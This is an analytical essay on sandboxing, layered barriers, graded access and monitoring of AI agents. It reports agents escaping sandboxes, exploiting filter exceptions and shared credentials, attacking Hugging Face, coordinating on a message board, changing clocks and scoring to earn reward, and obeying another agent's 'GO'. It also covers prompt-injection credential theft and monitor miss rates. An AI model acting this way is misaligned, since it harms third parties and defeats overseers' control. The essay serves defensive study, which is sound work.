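Full isolation is difficult mainly because no useful facility is ever completely cut off. Training data, software updates and new hardware have to go in, test results and finished models have to come out, and people go both ways. The Stuxnet worm reached Iran's Natanz enrichment plant without any internet connection.

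Supporters can reply that these transfers don't need a live connection. They can be few and one-way, and someone can inspect them. For incoming data, an operator can use a data diode, a device that physically carries signals in only one direction. A common design has a light transmitter at the outer end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the inner end, so software updates and saved web pages can go in but the equipment inside can't send a signal back. Ordinary downloading doesn't work over this link because the two computers can't confirm what has arrived. The sender therefore typically adds extra data that lets the receiver detect and repair errors.

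Before anything goes through the diode, staff can collect it on a separate machine, check where it came from and scan it for malicious code. They will miss some things, and a saved web page might still contain instructions meant to mislead the agent. But if those instructions tell the agent to send its data to a stranger, it has no way to do so.

The timing of transfers also matters. Over a live connection, an agent can try something, see the response and adjust, perhaps thousands of times before anyone looks. If staff instead review one outgoing batch a week, the agent gets one attempt and has to wait for the outcome. This removes much of the advantage of persistence, even if the reviewers are not very good at spotting hidden messages.

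Test results can be tiny. A complete list of passes and failures for ExploitGym's 898 tasks would fit in 113 bytes. Researchers usually want full transcripts too, because a score reveals little about how an agent behaved, but they could read those inside the facility. That would be inconvenient, and people with deadlines tend to find ways around inconvenient rules. If staff regularly bridge the air gap with their own laptops, it provides little isolation.

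The finished model is a harder case because it has to leave the facility at some point, and nobody can tell from inspecting a file of weights how the model will behave. Staff can verify that the file is the one they meant to release and that nothing else is leaving with it, but for the model's behaviour they have to rely on training and testing. The inspection reply is therefore good for data and updates, decent for test results, and weak for the model itself, which the facility exists to make.

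A stored copy of the web will always lack some pages, and software packages go out of date. In May, OpenAI's agents first looked for ways out because they couldn't get files that their tasks required. Developers who cut the connection without checking that each task is still possible may therefore give agents more reasons to look for an exit. They can reduce this risk by stocking the environment properly and removing broken tasks, but that means predicting what agents will need, which is easier for a spreadsheet exercise than for open-ended research.

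Customers want agents for work that requires outside access, such as reading today's news, booking travel and repairing software on live systems. The task that led to OpenAI's September escape was similar, a search for information about people. A model that leaves an isolated facility to do such work will eventually use the live internet, so critics can fairly question what the isolation achieved.

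Keeping a model offline during training and testing is worthwhile even if it can't stay offline after release. This is the riskiest period because the model's behavior is least settled, it is often least guarded, and mistakes can hurt people who never agreed to take part. By the time of release, its maker has had time to study how it behaves.

But this reply supports full isolation only for training and testing, and even there OpenAI has kept live access for some evaluations. Good behavior on saved pages doesn't establish how a model will behave on live websites. Someone has to connect it for the first time, and the developer then needs a way to decide how much it can reach.

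## The case for several barriers and graded access

An agent with no access can't do much. It can't fix a billing program it can't open, but once it can open the program, it can also break it. Supporters of layered containment accept some of that risk and try to limit the damage. Because they assume every barrier has a flaw, they arrange several so that an agent that gets past one still can't reach much. They also adjust each agent's access to suit the model and the job.

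Security firms made this case soon after the July intrusion. Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) argued that isolation has to be "layered and monitored rather than assumed". Rapid7 sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. AISI and Anthropic offer better evidence, because they run agents themselves and have published what went wrong.

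### What a second barrier adds

The simplest reason to add a second barrier is that the first may fail. While AISI was developing its container-escape benchmark, one model found and used a way out that the designers hadn't intended. AISI runs each container inside a virtual machine to guard against such escapes. Every successful escape in its tests used a weakness that was already public, so patching promptly and setting up containers carefully would probably prevent many of them. But AISI's designers missed a way out even though they knew what to look for.

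One barrier can also block a way around another. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why its coding agent, Claude Code, needs limits on both files and network traffic. An agent under an attacker's influence could send the user's private login keys to a stranger if its network traffic were not limited, and it could easily escape the sandbox and get network access if its file access were not limited.

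Even a working barrier may leave something important exposed. AISI once blocked an agent's outside network access, apart from internal proxies to language models, and asked it to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name and pieced together a timeline of AISI's research. A network filter doesn't hide such details, so someone has to remove them separately.

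Both sides could cite OpenAI's July incident. The network filter stopped an agent that had taken over its virtual machine, until the agent used the filter's exception for software packages. Supporters of layers would say that OpenAI should have guarded the exception better. Those who favour full isolation would reply that layered containment always ends up with exceptions. A second barrier also adds less protection if one fault can defeat both.

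### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it contains Claude in three products. The designs differ mainly because the users do.

Claude.ai is a chat service that can also write code and run it in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude can't access the user's computer, so the user has nothing to approve, and most of Anthropic's work goes into protecting its own servers and keeping customers apart. This is the safest of the three designs for the user but also the most limiting, because Claude can't work directly on the user's files or keep a workspace from one session to the next.

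Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine, because a coding agent is of little use without access to the code. At launch it could read files freely but needed permission to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic reasoned that developers can read commands and know which ones delete things. Anthropic later added an operating-system sandbox, in which Claude can read files and change those in the project folder but has no network access by default.

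Claude Cowork does general office work on the user's desktop. Most of its users can't judge shell code, so Anthropic didn't want their safety to depend on that judgment. Claude's commands run in a virtual machine that can access only the user's chosen folder and a settings folder on the computer. The user can let Claude read the chosen folder, edit it, or edit it without deleting anything, and company administrators can restrict which folders staff may choose.

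| Product | What Claude's code can reach | Cost | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai: temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files in the current session | A container to start; no lasting workspace | Nothing |
| Claude Code: sandbox on the developer's machine | Files on the machine, with changes limited to the project; no network by default | Little delay, but exceptions to configure | Understand commands and judge exceptions |
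| Claude Cowork: virtual machine on the user's desktop | The chosen folder and approved network addresses | A full virtual machine to start; less visibility for company security staff | Choose the folder |

The visibility problem surprised some of Anthropic's business customers. Companies often run software that watches employees' computers for signs of an attack, but the barrier that contained Claude also blocked this software, so strengthening one layer of protection weakened another. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

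In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like routine set-up instructions but also asked Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeat attempts. Because the request came from the user, Anthropic's checks on the model detected nothing unusual. Anthropic believes only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft. Claude Code's default sandbox gives the agent broad read access to files, so the network limit would have had to stop it alone.

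An outside party told Anthropic that, despite Cowork's network filter, a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The virtual machine worked as intended, but the network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own address, which Cowork has to contact to function. Anthropic fixed this by having the filter check whose session a request belongs to as well as where it is going.

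Claude Code also had flaws that let code in a project folder run before the user had agreed to trust the folder, when the barrier was in effect not yet in place. Anthropic noticed that the standard parts of its systems, such as gVisor and the hypervisors, had held, while the parts it had built around them had failed. This is a warning against creating "several barriers" by adding more of one's own software, because each new layer can have flaws too, and home-made layers have usually had the least testing.

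### Why approving each step worked poorly

Approval prompts may be a weaker barrier than they seem. They are meant to hold back risky actions until a person agrees, but Claude Code's users approved about 93% of requests, according to Anthropic's May account. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. These rates don't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they do push back when a question seems worth their time.

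In a more direct test, a research vendor hired by Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, swapped one routine request for a plainly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

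The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer would. People who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Even so, the 13.6% figure would need a very large correction to indicate a dependable safeguard.

Anthropic also tested an automatic reviewer, a model that checks commands before they run. It blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Since August this reviewer has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic recommends the reviewer as one layer inside a sandbox and advises people to keep checking high-stakes changes themselves.

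A sandbox makes most permission prompts unnecessary. If a command can only change the project folder and has no network access, it can run without anyone's permission because the operating system will block anything more. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in its internal use. At that rate, a developer who would have seen 50 prompts sees eight, and might still read them all. This figure shows that the sandbox is convenient, but it doesn't measure how much the sandbox reduces harm.

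The remaining 16% of prompts deserve more attention than the average prompt did before, since many of them will be requests to go outside the sandbox, and a tired developer can still approve a dangerous one. They are also hard to eliminate. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because people have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

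### Deciding how much an agent can reach

Graded access is a way to make those exceptions deliberately. The operator starts with the least access the agent needs for its task, restricts it further if the model is good at breaking into systems or the task involves practising break-ins, and withholds any action that can't be undone. The operator grants more access later if tests and monitored use justify it. The billing agent might get a copy of the project and a supply of software packages on its first day, but it couldn't send invoices until someone had checked a month of its work.

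Schemes for testing models base the degree of isolation mainly on the model's capability and the task. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* calls for a more secure sandbox when a model is more capable or a test has higher stakes. It classifies isolation on three scales: which tools the model can use, how well the sandbox protects the host computer, and what the agent can reach over a network. AISI leaves the choice for each test to a senior official and a technical lead.

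Separate scales help because an operator can be strict on one and lax on another without noticing. AISI's tests in July 2026 combined strong protection for the host with open internet access, even though AISI had published its toolkit the year before. People could use the scheme to describe that combination accurately, but someone still had to judge that it was a bad one.

OpenAI set a firmer minimum after its July incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes controls meant to prevent a single compromised workload (a job such as a training run or an evaluation) or supporting service from being enough to open the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI also requires stronger sandboxes for any workload that runs model-written code, and for software that an agent could take over through the output that software processes. It has removed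 shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of always-on permissions.

An engineer can check the rule about single compromises one component at a time, by assuming that an agent has taken over the component and working out what the agent could reach next. OpenAI's old package service would have failed this check because it had its own internet connection. The rule's main advantage is that it doesn't require anyone to believe that a component is free of flaws.

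OpenAI had only started to put these requirements in place in August. On 20 September, a model reached the internet through a gap in a DNS filter, which was enough on its own, according to the published accounts.

OpenAI applies its strictest safeguards to all hacking-related work and to anything involving Astra, a model it thought might have critical hacking ability. After the July incident, it stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload separately before letting it resume. Many Astra workloads were still paused in mid-August. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work, so access also depended on how much it wanted the results.

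Reversibility matters more in everyday use. Claude Code's automatic reviewer doesn't check actions that only read files. It also skips edits inside the project, because developers can inspect and undo those with version control. It checks other actions, such as shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. This matches the kinds of harm in Anthropic's incident log. In one case, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server.

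Some actions look trivial but are hard to undo. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what they had asked for. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. An operator who graded actions only by their apparent importance might well have allowed it, because removing one name from a list hardly sounds risky.

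The hardest part of applying the rule is judging the evidence. After the July intrusion, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to start agents on clearly defined, lower-risk work and to give them more autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature, but it didn't say how much evidence is enough. A lack of reported incidents may only mean that nobody was looking. Irregular's test machines had none for months, while Claude was breaking into real companies from them.

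Who can change the grade also matters. METR's *Isolation Levels*, the documentation for its testing system, describes a "standard" and a "strict" level. Sandboxes at both levels start with no internet access. At the strict level, the person who sets up a group of tests decides which addresses the agents can reach, and an individual test can't add to the list. If a test requests internet access when the group has none, the system does not run it. Staff can put one test on a higher level than the rest of its group, but not a lower one.

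METR's strongest sandboxes can't use graphics processors, the chips that most AI work needs. A tester can make an exception, but that part of the test then runs in an ordinary container that shares the host's kernel. If the test also runs untrusted code, METR suggests compensating, for example by removing internet access, monitoring more closely or having people approve actions. Layered containment works best this way, when someone notices that one barrier has become weaker and strengthens another. The standard level, which applies unless whoever runs the system chooses otherwise, is less strict. It usually uses an ordinary container, and each test sets its own network access.

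### Access that keeps widening

If a scheme lets people widen an agent's access, they will tend to widen it. By Anthropic's own account, giving Claude the power to take down an internal service went from unthinkable to routine within a year. Nothing in the account suggests that Anthropic was careless, and each step may have been sensible. But a critic could fairly ask what access Anthropic would refuse today but expect to allow next year.

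Users also tend to stop approving an agent's actions one by one as they gain experience. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter that summarised an Anthropic study, people new to Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, this had risen to more than 40%, which Anthropic called a "steady accumulation of trust". Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often while it works, so some of them still supervise it, but in a way that works only if they notice when something is going wrong.

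Settings files are more worrying, because people write a rule once and forget it. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule letting some commands run without a permission prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules covered an entire programming language, which in practice lets an agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

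Anthropic replies that more is lost by not deploying agents as they take on work that used to need a person or a whole team, until the balance "tips heavily toward adoption", provided that developers can make the products safe. It accepts that agents can do more damage as they gain abilities and access. It proposes making failures less likely through training and safeguards, and putting a hard limit on the damage from those that still happen.

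The benefits are real but hard to measure. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted automatic review submit about 25% more code changes. Those users chose to adopt it, so they may have differed from other users to begin with. They may also be submitting more changes without getting 25% more useful work done.

The argument also depends on how both the likelihood and the severity of failures change. Suppose better safeguards make serious failures ten times less likely, but wider access means that each one sets work back by a month instead of a day. The expected loss per task has then roughly tripled. If the company also runs more agents, the total expected loss grows further. Anthropic's conclusion could still be right if the benefits have grown faster, but a falling failure rate isn't enough to establish that.

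Operators can make widening an agent's access slower and easier to see. The University of Cambridge suggests that its developers start every agent's sandbox on a profile that allows common development services and blocks everything else. If a project needs more access, its developers list the extra addresses in a small file beside its code, where colleagues can see the additions. Anthropic's automatic reviewer ignores users' broadest permission rules while it is on. A determined manager can still grant too much access despite these measures, but they make it harder to do so by accident.

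Companies sometimes hold access back. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that the damage Claude Mythos Preview could do was too great for release, before any public disaster had forced it to act. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI announced cuts to internet access, but only after agents had broken into other organisations. A graded scheme is much more convincing when companies reduce access as well as expand it, and reduce it before anyone is hurt.

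An agent with a well-chosen grade of access can still use that access to do harm. METR warns its testers that isolation limits an agent's reach but doesn't control its behaviour inside those limits. It recommends that, when the stakes are high, a person review the agent's actions live and end the run if the agent exceeds its task. One specialist watching a single dangerous test should do better than a developer clicking through a hundred prompts. But there aren't enough specialists to watch every agent, and Cowork's users can't do the job themselves.

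## The case that barriers need trained and monitored models

A barrier doesn't change what an agent tries to do, so the third view in this dispute holds that developers must also train the agent not to look for a way out and monitor it while it works. OpenAI and Anthropic both argue this, and neither proposes giving up sandboxes. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) as a failure of security.

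Stronger sandboxes alone may not contain increasingly capable agents. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) relays a tester's finding that GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped an off-the-shelf virtual machine often enough to leave no doubt that it could.

### How training can teach an agent to break out

Earlier OpenAI models usually stopped when they reached a sandbox limit. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that often kept going. In one test, it was told to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only to Slack. But it followed the public benchmark's instructions, which said to submit results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published its work there, a step earlier models had given up on.

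Developers want agents to persist at tasks, but the training that teaches this can also reward them for breaking rules. OpenAI asked one agent to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site that had no way to set the time. The agent took administrator control of its machine and changed the time. It earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found that this sort of probing had increased during a training run that contributed to the July research model.

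Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations afterwards, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. When the researchers reran the hacking simulations on a version of the model from before this training and on several public Claude models, none misbehaved to the same degree.

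This is good evidence that training matters, because the researchers could compare the same model before and after. But another AI model simulated the results of every action, and "not to the same degree" allows for some misbehaviour. Even Claude models with Anthropic's normal training had broken into real companies from Irregular's machines.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both trying to remove the parts of training that teach models to misbehave. During a freeze of about a month that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its training mix for problems such as cheating and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after fixing them. OpenAI is making more use of scoring that considers how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and that rewards an agent for stopping safely when a task is impossible. It also found that its long-running model forgot instructions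 during long sessions, and that training the model to remember them kept it within bounds for longer.

It's hard to know whether such training has worked. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found, and calls the field "unsettled science". It has since added a test in which a hacking exercise has no permitted solution. Tests like this should catch failures like the summer's, but OpenAI warns that future incidents may look different.

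### The 100-fold result

Instructions can change an agent's behaviour without retraining. After the July intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model working on ExploitGym would compromise systems outside its task. Research models normally run with a short, generic system prompt, the instructions a model receives before its task. In the test, replacing this with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products, which encourage agents to stay within bounds, could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

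That's a very large effect from something OpenAI already had and hadn't used in the July evaluations. OpenAI found the effect retrospectively, in what it calls preliminary experiments. Its accounts name two different harnesses, ChatGPT's and that of its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI says the tendency "can" drop this far, but not how often it does. Because OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

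Even a 100-fold drop might not have prevented the attack. METR estimated that about 700 agents joined it, so a drop that applied evenly would have left about seven, and it took only one agent to find the 14 users' credentials and share them. Seven agents would have had far less computing time and fewer partners, so they might well have failed, but nobody knows how many the attack needed.

Small changes in wording may help too. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". In Irregular's tests, Claude was told it had no internet access, which was false. Anthropic thinks this may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it reached were real. An instruction not to use the internet still makes sense if someone has left the connection open.

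### What monitoring would have caught

OpenAI's other retrospective finding concerns chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system examines the reasoning an agent writes as it works, along with its actions. Before July, OpenAI used such monitors on many of its main training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not on the evaluations behind the intrusion. According to OpenAI, the system it had by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That page would have come by about 10 July, whereas the alert that led OpenAI to uncover the activity came on 19 July.

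OpenAI knew what to look for when it made this estimate, and had used the investigation's findings to improve monitoring for this type of behaviour in its reviews of old transcripts. A new incident that nobody had studied would be a fairer test. The escape on 20 September is the closest example, and monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes.

Monitoring also helps only where it is in use. On 20 July, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards by its long-running model since restoring staff access several weeks earlier. The same day, its responders found Hugging Face credentials that other agents had collected during evaluations without such monitoring. Anthropic had a similar gap, because it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. The Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter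 to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins.

For its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that evaluates the whole session, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user to review it. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more than before. OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. The test was rough, because the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in each replay.

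A monitor that blocks actions has to balance missed dangers against interruptions to ordinary work. Claude Code's automatic reviewer works in two stages, and Anthropic reports results for each from an early test. The quick first check missed 6.6% of Claude's overeager actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the overall miss rate to 17%. Over 10,000 harmless actions, the second check reduces interruptions from 850 to 40, which probably explains why Anthropic accepted more misses.

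In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

Outside testing has improved the reviewer since then. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples and recommended changes. Anthropic says the miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the revised reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

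### Is detection containment?

On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

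The alarm and the investigation both worked, but the agents carried on, which the technology blogger Alderson discusses under the heading "Detection is not containment". The earlier signs in May hadn't led to an effective response either. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, agrees with Alderson that detection wasn't the problem. It wants fixed checks that inspect each action before it runs and can block it, because nothing a model writes can change their rules.

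Alderson suspects that false alarms are part of the problem, since people stop believing a system that is usually wrong. Alderson's evidence includes Anthropic's admission that its reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives. Those flags concerned flawed training environments, not an escape in progress. But dismissing them kept those environments in training longer, and Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to its incidents.

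OpenAI has responded with a new rule for the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary. Its monitoring system pages staff about these alerts at any hour, and they are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the responders knew that the alert was genuine but didn't think it justified stopping the run. Under the new rule, they would be expected to pause the run if the alert had been classed as one of the most severe.

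OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the notification, so an agent could have about an hour before it is stopped. A response within that time could have prevented much of the damage at Hugging Face, which built up over many hours, but it would be far too slow to stop an agent from sending out a password. The rule also depends on a working off switch, and the automatic shutdown failed on 20 September, after OpenAI had announced the rule.

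Some monitors can block an action as well as report it. Anthropic now monitors its internal hacking evaluations with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe. If an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It therefore both detects and contains attempts, but only those it recognises.

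Alderson wouldn't accept that as a security fix. Engineers don't consider a known flaw repaired if the repair works 99.99% of the time, because an attacker can keep trying. According to Anthropic, attackers in a test of planted instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but in around 5–6% of cases when they had 100 attempts and could adapt.

The standard makes sense for known flaws but helps less with unknown ones, such as those OpenAI's agents used in July, because nobody can repair a flaw before finding it. The remaining defences are a second barrier or someone noticing the attack. Even critics who blame poor engineering tend to want more monitoring of some kind. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, considers the intrusion more a systems problem than an alignment problem, and asks why OpenAI wasn't doing standard monitoring of traffic in and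 out of its sandboxes. That monitoring doesn't require interpreting an agent's reasoning.

### When the agent does as it's told

Training and monitoring both work poorly when a harmful instruction seems to come from someone authorized to give it. In Anthropic's February exercise, for example, a deceived employee's request led Claude to send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 trials. Only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped it. Anthropic points out that a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same.

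All 25 trials used the same prompt, so the result is weak evidence of how often employees would fall for such a trick. But it shows that a well-behaved model can be dangerous when someone has misled its user. Anthropic concluded that developers should design the containment first and then work on the model's behaviour.

After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read Slack, so staff added a marker to the thread that would help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

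### Green's essay

In September, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assessed the dispute in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). He describes a security camp, which thinks the labs simply need better infrastructure, and an alignment camp, which thinks a sufficiently intelligent agent will be able to get around any sandbox, so containment depends on the agent not wanting to escape. Green accepts part of each argument.

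Green agrees with the security camp that the labs have handled containment badly, and calls the breakouts a "serious and unforgivable breach of trust". Green's explanation is mostly organisational. OpenAI's chief information security officer is responsible for products, but the failures happened in research, where it was unclear who could overrule the researchers and stop a run. Green won't believe this has changed until someone with that authority says so publicly. Green adds that nobody has tried containment properly, so it's impossible to tell whether the models or the infrastructure are at fault. This also weakens the alignment camp's case, because the events of July aren't evidence that good sandboxes fail if OpenAI didn't have them.

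Green argues that good sandboxes would not be enough, contrary to the security camp's conclusion. Useful agents need information from websites, databases and tools, so even a sandbox with no flaws must leave a channel open. The sandbox can force all traffic through that channel, but someone still has to inspect it. Green quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who describes thousands of researchers changing thousands of training environments, any of which may need new security checks after a change.

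Green argues that agents produce too much data for people to inspect, so the guard will have to be another model, probably a cheaper and less capable one. Developers would then have to trust a weaker model to contain a stronger one. According to Green, the guard needs at least some fraction of the agent's intelligence, and developers who can't build models they trust can't build a trustworthy guard either. Green cautiously cites METR's observation that GPT-5.6 Sol, when reviewing an agent's transcript, often adopted that agent's viewpoint.

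This argument is strong for agents that interact with the outside world, but weaker for training. Three weeks after Green's essay, OpenAI moved its frontier reinforcement learning to stored web pages, which removed much of the traffic that a guard would have to inspect. Guards can also have a narrower job than the agents they watch. Anthropic's automatic reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. It still misses some dangerous actions, but developers can measure how many, which is easier than establishing that a model is trustworthy in general.

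Green worries most about agents that are too eager to do as they're told, a problem neither camp really addresses. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. (Green says this agent had called the attack "clearly unethical", but OpenAI's account attributes those words to a different agent, which refused to take part.) OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Green takes this as an admission that the models don't know who they are working for.

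Green expects someone to exploit this with a worm, a malicious message that takes over one agent and gets it to pass the message on to others. OpenAI researchers have shown that models will spread such messages, though Green knew of no case outside tests. Green discusses Muse, Meta's personal agent, as a likely target but praises its design. Muse runs in a container and can't see the user's credentials, while separate software outside the container decides which actions to allow. Green still thinks a worm will eventually get through, because that software has to tell a legitimate request from a planted one, much as spam filters have tried to do for 30 years. The worm could spread without any agent leaving its sandbox, since passing on messages is part of the agents' job.

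## Whether several barriers fail separately or together

If many agents have the same guard, a message that gets past it on one agent will probably get past it on the others, which is partly why Green's worm is worrying. The same problem arises when an operator puts several barriers around one agent, where a second barrier helps only if it holds when the first has failed.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, that happens 10% of the time, and nine of the ten safeguards add nothing. The paper is about ways of aligning models, but the same arithmetic applies to sandboxes and network filters.

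### Two barriers that each fail 5% of the time

Suppose an agent has to get past two barriers to reach the internet, and each fails in 5% of runs (an illustrative figure). If the failures are independent, both barriers fail in 5% × 5% = 0.25% of runs, or one in 400. Multiplying is valid only if one barrier's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails.

A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several barriers at once. Safety engineers describe how common such faults are with the beta factor, which *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) defines as the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Suppose that share is a fifth. The shared fault then defeats both barriers in 1% of runs, and each barrier fails by itself in another 4%. The joint failure rate is about:

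0.2 × 5% + (0.8 × 5%)² = 1% + 0.16% = 1.16%

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) splits failures in the same way for groups of AI agents. In this example, the barriers are nearly five times as likely to fail together as they would be if they were independent, and the shared fault accounts for about 86% of joint failures.

Small rates add up over many runs. If p is the chance of joint failure in one run, the chance of at least one joint failure in 100 independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That gives 22% for the independent barriers and 69% for the barriers with a common cause. The table also includes three possible improvements to the second case.

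| Arrangement, with each barrier failing in 5% of runs | All barriers fail in one run | At least once in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two barriers, independent | 0.25% | 22% |
| Two barriers, a fifth of failures common-cause | 1.16% | 69% |
| The same two, plus a third with the same common cause | 1.01% | 64% |
| The same two, plus a third that fails independently of them | 0.06% | 6% |
| Two barriers, a tenth of failures common-cause | 0.70% | 51% |

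A third barrier with the same weakness hardly helps, because the shared fault still defeats every barrier in 1% of runs. Halving the share of common-cause failures helps more, without adding a barrier. Adding an independent third barrier helps far more than either. The model is crude, since a real fault might defeat only two of the three barriers, but it shows that the number of barriers is a poor measure of protection.

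### When runs aren't independent

The 100-run figures assume that one run doesn't affect the others. That assumption fails if agents share discoveries, even when the barriers have nothing in common.

With the same two independent barriers, the chance that at least one agent finds a way past the first over 100 runs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and the chance for the second is the same. If agents can share what they find, and a method that works in one run works in the others, the group has a 98.8% chance of learning how to pass both. Without sharing, the chance was 22%, because a single agent had to pass both barriers by itself.

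Something like this happened on the agents' message board in July. According to METR, within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. Training can also spread a successful trick, though more slowly.

A fault that is present from the start can also link runs. "Fails 5% of the time" could mean that a barrier fails in one run out of 20, or that there is a 5% chance it has a hole from the first day. In the second case, the chance of any joint failure stays at 0.25% or 1.16% however many runs there are, provided that an agent would find the hole in every run. But if the hole exists, all 100 runs are exposed. Irregular's open connection was a fault of this kind, so the 22% and 69% figures could overstate the chance of a first failure and understate how bad it would be.

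Independence also matters when someone repeatedly attacks a single safeguard. Anthropic reported that, on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, planted instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed 9.5% of the time. The lower observed rate after 100 attempts might mean that Claude resists some attacks however often someone tries them.

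But the gap between 9.5% and 5–6% proves little, because 0.1% is a rounded number. A true rate of 0.055% would round to the same figure and give 5.4% over 100 independent attempts, which is within the observed range. The attackers also adapted as they went, so their attempts weren't independent.

### What barriers have in common

The kernel is the most obvious shared component. A flaw in the host's kernel can defeat process restrictions and containers together, and a flaw in a virtual machine's own kernel can do the same to any barriers inside that machine. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. According to Anthropic, two work from outside the machine's kernel and would survive if an agent took full control of the machine. The other four depend on that kernel. Anthropic deliberately kept them minimal and relies on the outer two for the rest, which is sensible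 because those four could all fail together.

A shared service can have the same effect. Many of OpenAI's containers could reach the same package service, so they offered much less separation than one would expect from so many containers.

Barriers can also fail together when they rely on the same credentials. OpenAI reports that on 13 July agents obtained the package service's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials. Any check that trusted the key would have accepted them, so adding more such checks wouldn't have helped. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends that each application or workload have its own credentials, with separate ones for testing and production.

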